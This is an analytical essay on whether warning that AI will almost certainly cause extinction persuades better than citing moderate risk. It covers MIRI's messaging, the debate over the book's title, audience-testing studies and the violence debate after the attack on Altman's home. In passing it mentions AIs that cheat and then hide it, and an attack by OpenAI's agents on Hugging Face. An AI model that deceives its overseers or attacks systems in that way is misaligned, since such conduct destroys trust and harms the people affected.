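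*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very probably doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. But it objects that thinking in terms of "dying with dignity" is depressing and won't help everyone maximise those odds. It proposes "playing to your outs" instead. In card games, outs are the cards that could still save a losing hand, and a player who is far behind should play as if one of them will come.

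Yudkowsky avoided this approach because he thought that people who plan only for the worlds where they can still win tend to assume one convenient miracle, and then another, until their plans apply only to a world that almost certainly isn't theirs. He believed that surprises sometimes help, but rarely the ones people have counted on, and that only people who had kept facing the real situation would be ready to use them. A good card player can avoid counting on miracles by working out how likely each card is, but it is much harder to work out the odds for the future of AI.

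Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, disagreed more fundamentally. In "Success without dignity" (2023) he argued that humanity might avoid catastrophe even if it doesn't handle the problem very well. He imagined companies training AIs of roughly human ability with fairly basic precautions, such as rewarding them accurately, testing them and having AIs check one another. These precautions might make the AIs safe to use even if nobody had found a deep solution to alignment. Large numbers of them could then work on safety research and on defence against more dangerous systems.

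Karnofsky didn't say this would happen, and he thought it would take some luck, but he considered such luck quite possible. Yudkowsky would call it a miracle. They disagree about whether basic precautions could work on AIs of human ability, and whether those AIs could then help with stronger ones before it was too late. If Karnofsky is right, ordinary safety work could greatly improve the chance of survival even without a halt. On Yudkowsky's view, the same work earns a little of what he calls dignity, and may be most useful in practice for preparing people to take advantage of a halt.

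## Does saying "nearly certain" persuade better than saying "a serious risk"?

MIRI and the moderates, who favour gradual measures, each think their own message is both true and better publicity. Scott Alexander noted this coincidence in his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The moderates expect a cautious message to keep them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI expects the public to be sick of cautious messages and ready to act once somebody states the case without hedging. MIRI answered "moral clarity" when Alexander, who was helping to award grants, asked why he should fund it instead of a better-connected group.

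Both could be partly right, since a senator and an AI researcher may respond to different messages. A message can also raise people's estimate of the danger without changing how they vote.

### The case for courage

Soares set out MIRI's side in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in June 2025, three months before the book. He wants people who worry about AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. One reason he gives is that listeners are more likely to treat extinction as an obvious and serious threat if the speaker does, while an apologetic tone teaches them that it is an embarrassing thing to believe. He also thinks nobody needs to present this as a fringe worry, since Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share it.

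Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe humanity "completely off the map", and that this might start in as little as three years. The guests had been hiding their real fear from someone who already shared it. When Soares tells such stories, people sometimes answer that politicians say whatever they think their supporters want to hear. He isn't free to give the details that might settle the matter.

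Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for reactions to advance copies of their book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time to read it, a much better response than Soares had expected. He also got a good response from prominent people he was only remotely connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

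Soares admits that other groups responded less well. Few of the very famous people he emailed without an introduction replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some praised the book privately. He and his colleagues tried to keep a table of everyone they had asked, but gave up when it became too chaotic. Five out of seven can't be taken as an overall success rate, because it comes from one of the most receptive groups.

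Also, nobody sent the same seven people an equally blunt book that put the risk at 20% for comparison. According to Soares, some of the readers with remote connections said this was an important issue that people should be discussing, which someone who puts the risk at 10% could also say. The endorsements are good evidence that respected people will endorse a blunt book about extinction, but we can learn little from them about whether its near-certainty helped.

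### One veto, two lessons

Soares and a friend drew opposite conclusions from the California governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit that AI could cause extinction, and to propose rules strong enough to prevent that. The first drafts had very weak enforcement, and the legislature weakened the enforcement further before passing the bill.

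One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice had been wrong. The drafter thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if they had watered it down a little more. Soares thought the message had been too weak. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to J. D. Vance, who said it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Both men were objecting to regulation of an ordinary young industry, so Soares concluded that they hadn't understood the bill as a response to a threat of extinction.

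He thinks the proposal's mildness was partly to blame. People who believed that everyone was about to die would ask for more than annual reports, so a politician who hears the warning and then reads the bill may suspect another motive. This worry is reasonable, but the drafters could have believed in the danger and asked for the most they thought they could get.

Soares accepts that the veto doesn't settle the argument, because each side had an explanation for it. He and his friends also disagreed about how to read other events. In a rather dismissive podcast conversation, Cruz asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity. Vance, after reading a scenario about AI getting out of control, said he didn't know whether America could pause if China might not. Some of Soares's friends thought these were bad signs, but he thought they were good ones because both politicians had started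 to engage with the real danger. If talk of red tape is evidence that a message was too timid, and a dismissive question about killer robots is evidence that bluntness is working, it is hard to say what evidence would show that bluntness had failed.

Buck Shlegeris asked whose mind a stronger bill would have changed, since it would hardly have won over the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against the actual one. Soares answered that he had wanted a bill designed openly around the threat of extinction, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill less likely to pass but would have a better effect on the public conversation, though he said hindsight might have altered his memory. If he remembered correctly, even Soares expected bluntness to lose votes, but he thought it was worth it. He worries that the actual bill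 taught politicians to see AI as a problem that safety reports could largely solve. Shlegeris thinks the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what he wanted.

The drafter changed their mind a little in 2025, saying that the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in politics without seeming extreme. But they still weren't sure that a more courageous bill would have done better, because what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Shlegeris thinks the window has moved almost entirely because AI has become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. In his experience, stories about AIs that cheat and then hide it have changed minds at least as much as new capabilities have.

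### Two kinds of boldness

A person can be bold by saying plainly what they believe, or by believing something extreme. Hubinger was blunt when he wrote that AI could kill all humans, but his estimate, above 10% within a decade, was moderate by MIRI's standards. Somebody else might privately put the risk at 95% but talk to politicians only about biological weapons. Soares wrote his essay mainly for people like that, and it gives someone like Hubinger no reason to raise his estimate.

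Soares's own examples also work at moderate odds. He says that if a car is speeding towards the edge of a cliff, it is cowardly to suggest a discussion of "gravity risks" instead of shouting "STOP". But a passenger who saw a 20% chance of going over the edge would also shout. When Shlegeris questioned him, Soares explained that people in AI safety get lost in arguments about whether the risk is 90% or "only" 25%, and then sound unsure when an official asks how bad things are. He would rather they start with what they agree on, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing, and that this is reckless. That message doesn't include a probability, and nearly every moderate in this dispute could say it.

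Shlegeris doubted that this was why people in policy hold back. He knew nobody who spoke timidly to officials because they were torn between 25% and 90%. He thought a much bigger obstacle was that many of the people warning about AI work for AI companies, which makes it harder to convince outsiders that the situation is crazy. Another participant found it hard to believe that everyone Shlegeris knew spoke with conviction when the stakes felt high. A third guessed that people hedge because they fear their position will be unwelcome, not because they are unsure of it.

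One participant gave a better reason for hedging. For somebody who puts the risk at about 25%, a badly managed halt could make many possible futures worse, so that person can't honestly say "this should stop" without qualification. The participant compared such an unqualified call to the confidence of Iranian leftists who campaigned to end the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it.

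Shlegeris also advises against acting as if a belief is obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and may feel unable to ask why anyone would believe it. He tries to state his concerns plainly while indicating which ones are harder to accept. For example, he finds it easier to persuade people that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take their things. Soares agrees that nobody should be condescending or pretend to find something obvious. Both rely on their own experience of such conversations.

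Soares goes further when he calls evasive talk in Washington "useless at best". Muehlhauser observes that most of the concrete progress came from people working behind the scenes, which counts against Soares's claim if those people kept quiet about extinction. But people can work behind the scenes and still say what they think. Some of Soares's best evidence comes from private dinners, and Muehlhauser also wants people with the grimmest views to argue for them loudly. Soares's argument is strongest against people who never mention their main worry. He points out that someone who talks only about biological weapons this year will have less credibility when they return next year to say that everyone is going to die.

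### The fight over the title

When the book came out in September 2025, some people who share much of its worry objected to its title. Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, answered them four days later in *The title is reasonable*. He had heard complaints that Yudkowsky and Soares were exaggerating, that their overconfidence would damage the whole field's credibility, and that it was a pity the simplest and most extreme view would be the most visible. Arnold rejected the charge of exaggeration outright, because their years of consistent writing show that they believe what the title says. He was more sympathetic to the complaint about visibility, but thought that people who preferred another thesis should argue for it in public.

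Arnold is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares. He estimated that if somebody builds superintelligence under the book's conditions, there is about a 60% chance that everyone dies and about an 80% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. He considered whether a title like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses" would have united more of the people worried about AI, and concluded "maybe". That title would have fitted his estimates better and avoided the dispute over whether a few people might survive.

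Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, gave the clearest argument that a weaker claim would persuade better. He hadn't finished the book when he commented, but his impression was that it defended a risk above 98%. He thought this was very hard to justify, while a risk above 20% would be "highly defensible" and enough for many of the same conclusions. Showing even a 5% chance of survival would refute the first claim but not the second. Nanda expected thoughtful readers to attack the book's confidence and reject its message too, though he still thought the book would probably do more good than harm.

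Some readers did react this way. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it needs. The reviewer also says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which leaves out the "if" in their title. But Reason is a libertarian magazine, so its reviewer would probably also have disliked a book that used a 20% risk to argue for the same restrictions.

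Greenblatt accused Yudkowsky and Soares of a motte and bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under attack. The safer claim is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence directly by scaling up current methods, with no better understanding. The bolder one, which he thought they clearly intended, is that everyone will die on the present course unless there is a miracle or a very long pause. He thinks that AIs slightly better than human researchers might do an enormous amount of alignment work before anyone builds superintelligence. Arnold conceded that his own wording was a little like a motte and bailey. If Greenblatt is right, some readers who accept the title will believe more than its defenders are prepared to justify.

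Arnold also made a tactical case for the book. By his account, Yudkowsky and Soares spent about eight years toning down their message because people told them they were bad at publicity. As they see it, the movement they had helped start was meanwhile drawn into supporting OpenAI, which set off a dangerous race. He also thinks a movement benefits from having an extreme wing, as the American civil rights movement had both Martin Luther King and Malcolm X. Someone who wants international coordination short of a shutdown can point to Yudkowsky and ask for less.

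The extreme message could work even if it convinced nobody, because it would only have to make the moderates look reasonable. But it could also discredit them by association.

### Who caused the backlash?

Amodei thinks sensational warnings about AI have already backfired. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent. They used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although the danger was closer.

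He also disputes the argument itself. He disagrees that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", and thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his view, they assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, while the models his company studies have a wide range of humanlike motives. He still considers misalignment a real risk, and wants limited rules now and stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows.

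Bensinger called the opening of the essay a tirade full of strawmen. He found it odd that Amodei calls despair about alignment self-fulfilling and then dismisses the chance of an agreement with China, since that dismissal seems more likely to be self-fulfilling. His main complaint was about candour. He thinks a company building something so dangerous should warn people as loudly as possible, but Amodei gave his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" only when an interviewer asked. Hardly anyone outside the field, Bensinger thinks, knows what those words mean. He would judge Anthropic by its average public statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, rather than by its most frightening paragraphs.

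Bensinger was asking Anthropic for the plain speech Soares recommends, not for a statement that the situation is hopeless. Amodei could speak that plainly without changing his estimate. Bensinger wrote that everything he had said was compatible with thinking the company might solve alignment.

Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI, objected to the word "inevitable" in Liron Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He said that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would relax instead of trying to prevent it. He put the risk from building superintelligence with current techniques at probably over 90%, and the overall risk at between 60% and 90%. Most of his optimism comes from the chance that nobody will build it that way. He also said that Amodei, by calling people "quasi-religious", was contributing to the backlash Amodei had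 warned about.

The charge of strawmanning is only partly fair. Yudkowsky replied that the result for humanity would be the same whether a superintelligence has one goal or a hundred. That answers the point about a "single" goal. But Amodei also doubts that AIs will pursue their goals so coherently, and the reply doesn't address that doubt.

Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated campaign by business interests and on the human habit of treating every year without a disaster as proof that the warnings were overblown. He grants that some campaigners made mistakes, such as the pause letter of March 2023, which Yudkowsky had thought too mild to sign. If the letter caused some of the backlash, that part was a reaction to the request for a pause, not to a claim of near-certain extinction. Neither Amodei nor Zvi offers data that would separate these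 causes.

### What happens when people test the messages?

Since 2024 several groups have tested warnings about AI on ordinary people. AI Impacts, which ran the large survey of AI researchers, showed about 500 Americans various arguments that AI is dangerous. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the average rating for every argument fell between 2 and 3 on the scale of how compelling it was. The arguments that most raised people's estimates of doom were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, ahead of those about dangerous new AI agents, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst.

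That is awkward for Soares, who recommends asking dismissive people what they know that the Nobel laureates don't. His advice may still work with an official who wants to side with the experts. According to a discussion of the results on AI Impacts, the arguments had the opposite effect when people also read counterarguments. One participant suggested following every counterargument with a reply, hoping that the mere existence of an objection would then sway people less.

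In the next and larger test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people to see which topics would mobilise them. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, have little feeling for exponential growth, and ignore dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They think the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the message.

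This last point is an inference from research on how people react to thoughts of death, rather than from a test of the title. A 20% chance of extinction also reminds people of death, so the same reasoning would apply to it. The study therefore gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs and children, but it doesn't help them choose between saying 20% and saying 95%.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, because it did change opinions about a threat to everyone's life. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract to the film's viewers. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

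A test in the summer of 2026 suggests that a real event can have a similar effect for AI. The research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script backed its warnings of catastrophe by citing Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced these names with an account of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

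Engagious calls the effect sizable but gives no figures. Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the attack may not account for the whole effect. Still, the result fits what Soares had noticed about stories of AIs that cheat, and it would explain why an appeal to experts did so badly in the earlier survey.

Engagious also found that people supported the six policies it tested, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Campaigners for such measures may not need to convince anybody that extinction is likely. MIRI probably does, because the halt it wants wasn't among the six and would require much larger sacrifices.

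The study closest to MIRI's message took place at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, interviewed him on stage and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could carry on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both before and after. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

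| How much people knew about the topic | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect of people hearing the arguments for the first time. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may mean nothing. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and had high estimates before Soares began. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with Soares, who was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't show how the same audience would have reacted to a more moderate speaker.

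The study does show that a blunt case can survive objections on stage, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. He moved some people towards his view, but after more than an hour most hadn't changed their answer, and the median was still two categories below "near certain".

None of these experiments compares near-certainty with moderate odds. A researcher could test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same warning with only the probability changed, say 95% in one version and 20% in the other. The researcher would need to measure both what people believed and what they were willing to do, and ideally ask again a few months later. Until somebody runs such a test, both sides are guessing when they say their number persuades better.

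### After publication

Stewart mentioned to Shapira that the book became a New York Times bestseller. The title therefore didn't put buyers off, though sales don't show how many of them agreed with it. The effect on politicians is harder to measure. In June 2025, according to Soares, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. By September, it seemed to Arnold that some senators were raising the risk of extinction on their own initiative, but the book can hardly have been the cause, because it had been out for only four days.

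Polls can't easily show an effect either, because so many people were worried beforehand. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, while 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the same statement, which they could do because it doesn't say how large the risk is.

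People can agree with such a sentence and still care more about other things. Trippenbach and colleagues note that in a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. In an earlier survey about the same statement on extinction, 26% of people disagreed with it, most often because they thought other priorities were more important. MIRI could plausibly argue that this is why it should say 95%, since people might make AI their top concern if they thought it was nearly certain to kill them. But this won't work on people who think 95% is absurd.

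The most attention came a year after the book, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger replied. Both men had worked inside a leading company, and the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier, so we can't attribute the attention to Hubinger's moderate estimate. MIRI's years of campaigning may also have prepared the audience. But Coxon and Hubinger reached far more people than the book did, and neither had said that failure was nearly certain.

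## Does the claim of near-certain death do harm?

In the discussion under Arnold's defence of the book's title, one critic said that many smart and caring people had put their lives on hold or made bad decisions because they expected superintelligence either to kill them or to bring a guaranteed utopia. The critic didn't favour rushing ahead, and was almost tempted to stop AI over even a tiny risk of extinction if pressing a button could do it. But no such button exists, and the critic thought that convincing large numbers of people they are doomed was a harmful way to get a slowdown.

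Arnold called this position understandable and didn't deny the harm. He answered that, on the evidence, humanity is "pretty doomed", and that people who disagree tend to react to the mood of the argument instead of its content.

Neither offered figures, and the critic was generalising from acquaintances. *On AI Doom*, a blog essay from May 2026, describes a different impression from conversations with friends and strangers, who increasingly knew about the threat but weren't emotionally affected by it. Both impressions could be right if the critic mostly knows people who have spent years thinking about superintelligence.

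Whether putting your life on hold is a mistake depends on whether the belief is true. Soares hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. Someone who sees a 54% chance of dying before a pension starts should value it at 46% of its usual worth, while someone who sees a 10% chance should value it at 90%. The gloomier estimate therefore justifies different plans, and if it is wrong, those plans will hurt the people who made them. But the critic's friends were also counting on utopia, and moderates encourage that belief at least as much as MIRI does. Amodei, for example, splits the future between disaster and triumph, with hardly any chance of an outcome in which a pension would matter.

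Despair can also lead people to stop trying to prevent the catastrophe. In February 2023, less than a year after the "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In a follow-up session (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), the host Ryan Sean Adams said the episode had left him "kind of shaken". He read out a line he attributed to someone at MIRI, "We've given up hope, but not the fight", and asked Yudkowsky what he made of it. Yudkowsky replied that there was nothing better to do than pursue mediocre ideas until the world ends.

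The book's website is much more hopeful. In *Are you just pessimistic?* Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity can "hit the brakes", and that with a lot more time it could get into a good position to build superintelligence safely. They also say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power, biotechnology and human nature. Their hope now rests mainly on a halt, which doesn't require solving alignment first. A halt gives frightened readers something to work for, but it won't comfort those who believe the 95% and think governments will never agree to one.

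### The attack on Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI affidavit, describes an attack in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. At about 3:37 a.m., a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at a property belonging to OpenAI's Sam Altman and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The affidavit identifies him as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, whom police arrested at the headquarters. Nobody reported any injuries. Police found him carrying kerosene and a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors and discussed "our impending extinction".

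Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years and notes that he is presumed innocent. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder, alleging that he tried to kill Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry 19 years to life, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

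ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set the man's preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

*AI Existential Risk* (2026), a post on a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name, calls human extinction from AI "nearly certain" and recommends Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Three days after the attack, an FBI official said investigators still had work to do on the account, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The post also cites Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% and Amodei's of 25%, and accuses the companies of "gambling with our lives", a phrase Coxon later used in September. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he had absorbed the moderates'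 estimates and the language of gambling as well as MIRI's conclusion. The post itself calls for treaties, protests and campaigning.

Some supporters of the industry blamed the people who warn of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should take a serious look at what they had "helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and long-standing critic of the movement, named Yudkowsky. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence". Others replied to Krishnan that AI executives had often warned of disaster too. *On AI Doom* quotes Altman himself saying in 2015 that AI would "probably lead to the end of the world".

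The campaign groups condemned the attack and denied that Moreno-Gama had been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, none of them an explicit call to violence, and that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI, a smaller group that protests at the companies' offices, said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told firmly that it would. PauseAI argues that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

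About five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff to shelter in place after callers reported that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. *You can't trust violence*, an essay from inside the AI safety movement, calls this the first credible threat of political violence motivated by AI safety. The threat surprised the writer because Stop AI had followed a policy of nonviolence from the start.

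An attacker can hold a belief that didn't cause the attack. To show that the claim of near-certain death caused this one, somebody would have to show that the attack probably wouldn't have happened without it, and no court has yet heard the evidence. A man may attack somebody because he is ill and choose Altman because of his beliefs. The belief is also common, at least in a mild form, since nearly half of the participants in the 2023 survey agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (April 2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence.

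People have also turned to violence over AI for other reasons. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes how, a few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise.

None of this shows that Weiss-Blatt is wrong. A message could make violence slightly more likely among a very large audience, and a handful of attacks would be too few to show the effect. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told CNN in a report carried by KRDO that it is "not unusual" for a movement like this to produce a radical flank. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, doesn't think it is appropriate to blame the AI safety community,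 but he wants it to work continuously to prevent radicalisation.

### Would a lower number be safer?

After the attack, several critics argued that anyone who really believed AI would kill everybody would approve of violence, so those who condemned it must be insincere or cowardly. Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One critic applied this argument to anyone who believes AI leaders will "likely" cause extinction.

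That argument also applies at moderate odds. A 20% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, and a 95% chance to 7.6 billion. If high stakes alone could justify an attack, either number would be enough, and the critics would have to accuse Hubinger and Amodei of the same thing. Someone who had read only that the companies were taking a 20% risk of killing his family might be just as angry.

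Soares rejects the idea that high stakes justify violence. "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones," he writes in a post that Zvi quotes. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He asks whether you would have to be 10%, 50% or 99.9% certain that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies, and answers that the probability doesn't matter because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

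Yudkowsky thinks violence against AI companies is just as useless. If the head of one AI company quit, the owners would replace him, and if one company closed, its researchers would join others and its rivals would buy the chips. No single researcher knows a secret that the work depends on. Preventing one coal-fired power station keeps the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity. By Yudkowsky's account, everyone would still die, slightly later. Only a worldwide ban would help, and the movement needs support from governments and the public to get one.

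The near-certainty view gives people a stronger reason to avoid violence. In the earlier example of two campaigns, a successful halt raised the chance of survival by 90 percentage points for someone who put the risk at 95%, and by 15 points for someone who put it at 20%. Suppose that an attack makes a halt one percentage point less likely by discrediting those who want it. At a 95% risk, the attack lowers the chance of survival by 0.9 points, a loss of 72 million expected lives. At a 20% risk, the loss is 12 million. The more someone thinks depends on a treaty, the more they should fear anything that makes politicians ashamed to support one. According to The AI Daily Brief, Soares warned that killing in the name of a cause makes leaders feel like cowards giving in to terrorists if they back it.

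Some readers disputed Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements are statistically more successful, especially in countries with functioning police. One objected that successful violent movements tend to justify or hide what they did, and cited the American revolutionaries as an example of violence that worked. Another had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Someone else replied that few academics would want to publish a paper finding that violence works. These doubts weaken the general rule, but Yudkowsky's argument about AI doesn't depend on it, because even if violence sometimes topples a government, it can't stop every company in every country from buying chips.

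Another complaint was that these condemnations rest on a calculation about whether violence works, so people who refrain only because it is ineffective might change their minds when it looks effective. Zvi replies that people stress the ineffectiveness because it is the less obvious point, and that violence would be immoral even if it worked.

MIRI does want governments to use force to enforce a law. In his 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which opponents have often misquoted as a call to bomb data centres. He distinguishes between punishment under a law, which people know in advance how to avoid, and a private attack, which nobody can foresee. A commenter accepted that predictable force is better but doubted that states always use force predictably. That is a reasonable worry about a treaty, but it doesn't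 mean that proposing a law encourages a man with a firebomb. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the same ban as everybody else and otherwise to fear no violence, "nor fire in the night".

Whether a warning does harm may depend more on its wording than on the probability it gives. Zvi asks campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, even if they think it accurate. But he defends saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, because he considers that a statement about cause and effect, not moral blame. By this standard, calling superintelligence a gamble may be riskier than saying it will kill everyone, because people who call it a gamble are usually accusing particular people of playing with everyone's lives.

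### If the years pass and nothing happens

If everyone is still alive in 2040, many people will conclude that MIRI was wrong, but several histories could lead to that outcome.

| What has happened by 2040 | Does it refute the claim? | What most people will notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is far more capable, but nobody has built superintelligence | No | Fifteen years of warnings without a disaster |
| Governments have enforced a halt | No | Fifteen years of warnings without a disaster |
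| Somebody has safely built superintelligence with methods that researchers understand much better | No, though people will argue about whether the methods were "remotely like" today's | A failed prophecy |
| Somebody has safely built superintelligence with roughly present methods | Very nearly | A failed prophecy |

Only the last history tests the claim, since the claim is compatible with weaker AIs being safe. To judge the claim fairly, people would have to know whether a given system counts as superintelligence and how its makers built it, which is much harder than counting the years that pass without disaster.

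MIRI's side sometimes attaches a date to its prediction. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity doesn't have ten years left, while Hubinger puts the chance of extinction in that time above 10%. If everyone is alive in 2036, Soares will have given that outcome a bit less than 50% and Hubinger a bit less than 90%, which would favour Hubinger by roughly two to one. That is mild evidence, and it would barely affect the conditional claim. But Soares, unlike Hubinger, couldn't say he had expected humanity to survive the decade.

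A warning can also lose credibility because people acted on it. *On AI Doom* reviews earlier scares, including the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 to $600 billion on repairs. Hardly anything broke, and much of the public decided the danger had been a hoax, though many systems would have failed without the repairs. A successful halt would leave MIRI in the same position, since nobody could point to the catastrophe it had prevented.

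Adams raised the older complaint that every generation expects the end of the world. Yudkowsky answered with a formula from the mathematician Laplace. If a kind of event has happened s times in n trials, and you know nothing else, the chance that it happens next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If you count nuclear weapons as the one earlier technology that people said would destroy the world, the chance that AI will do so is (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or one in three. With ten earlier false alarms, it would be one in twelve. The result depends on which alarms you include, and Yudkowsky jokes that you could add a neighbour who once said the sky was falling. He thinks the only way to avoid this problem is to learn how nuclear weapons and AI work. He is right that a list of other people's mistakes contains no information about AI. But most people will never study how AI is trained, so they will judge the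 warning partly by the record of those who give it.

Public attention can fade even when no forecast has failed. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy podcast with Soares, recalls that more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Then people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and talk of extinction died down, though it came back in September 2026. MIRI could limit the damage by repeating, whenever it states its claim, that it doesn't know when anyone will build superintelligence. It says so in its book, but Weiss-Blatt still took the claim to mean that extinction was "imminent".

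### A bet that people might take

Calling superintelligence a gamble may also do harm, by making an unacceptable project sound like a reasonable bet. A 75% chance of curing most diseases can sound attractive to someone who thinks mainly about the prize. *On AI Doom* notes that Amodei calls himself an optimist because he puts the chance of a really bad outcome at only 25%.

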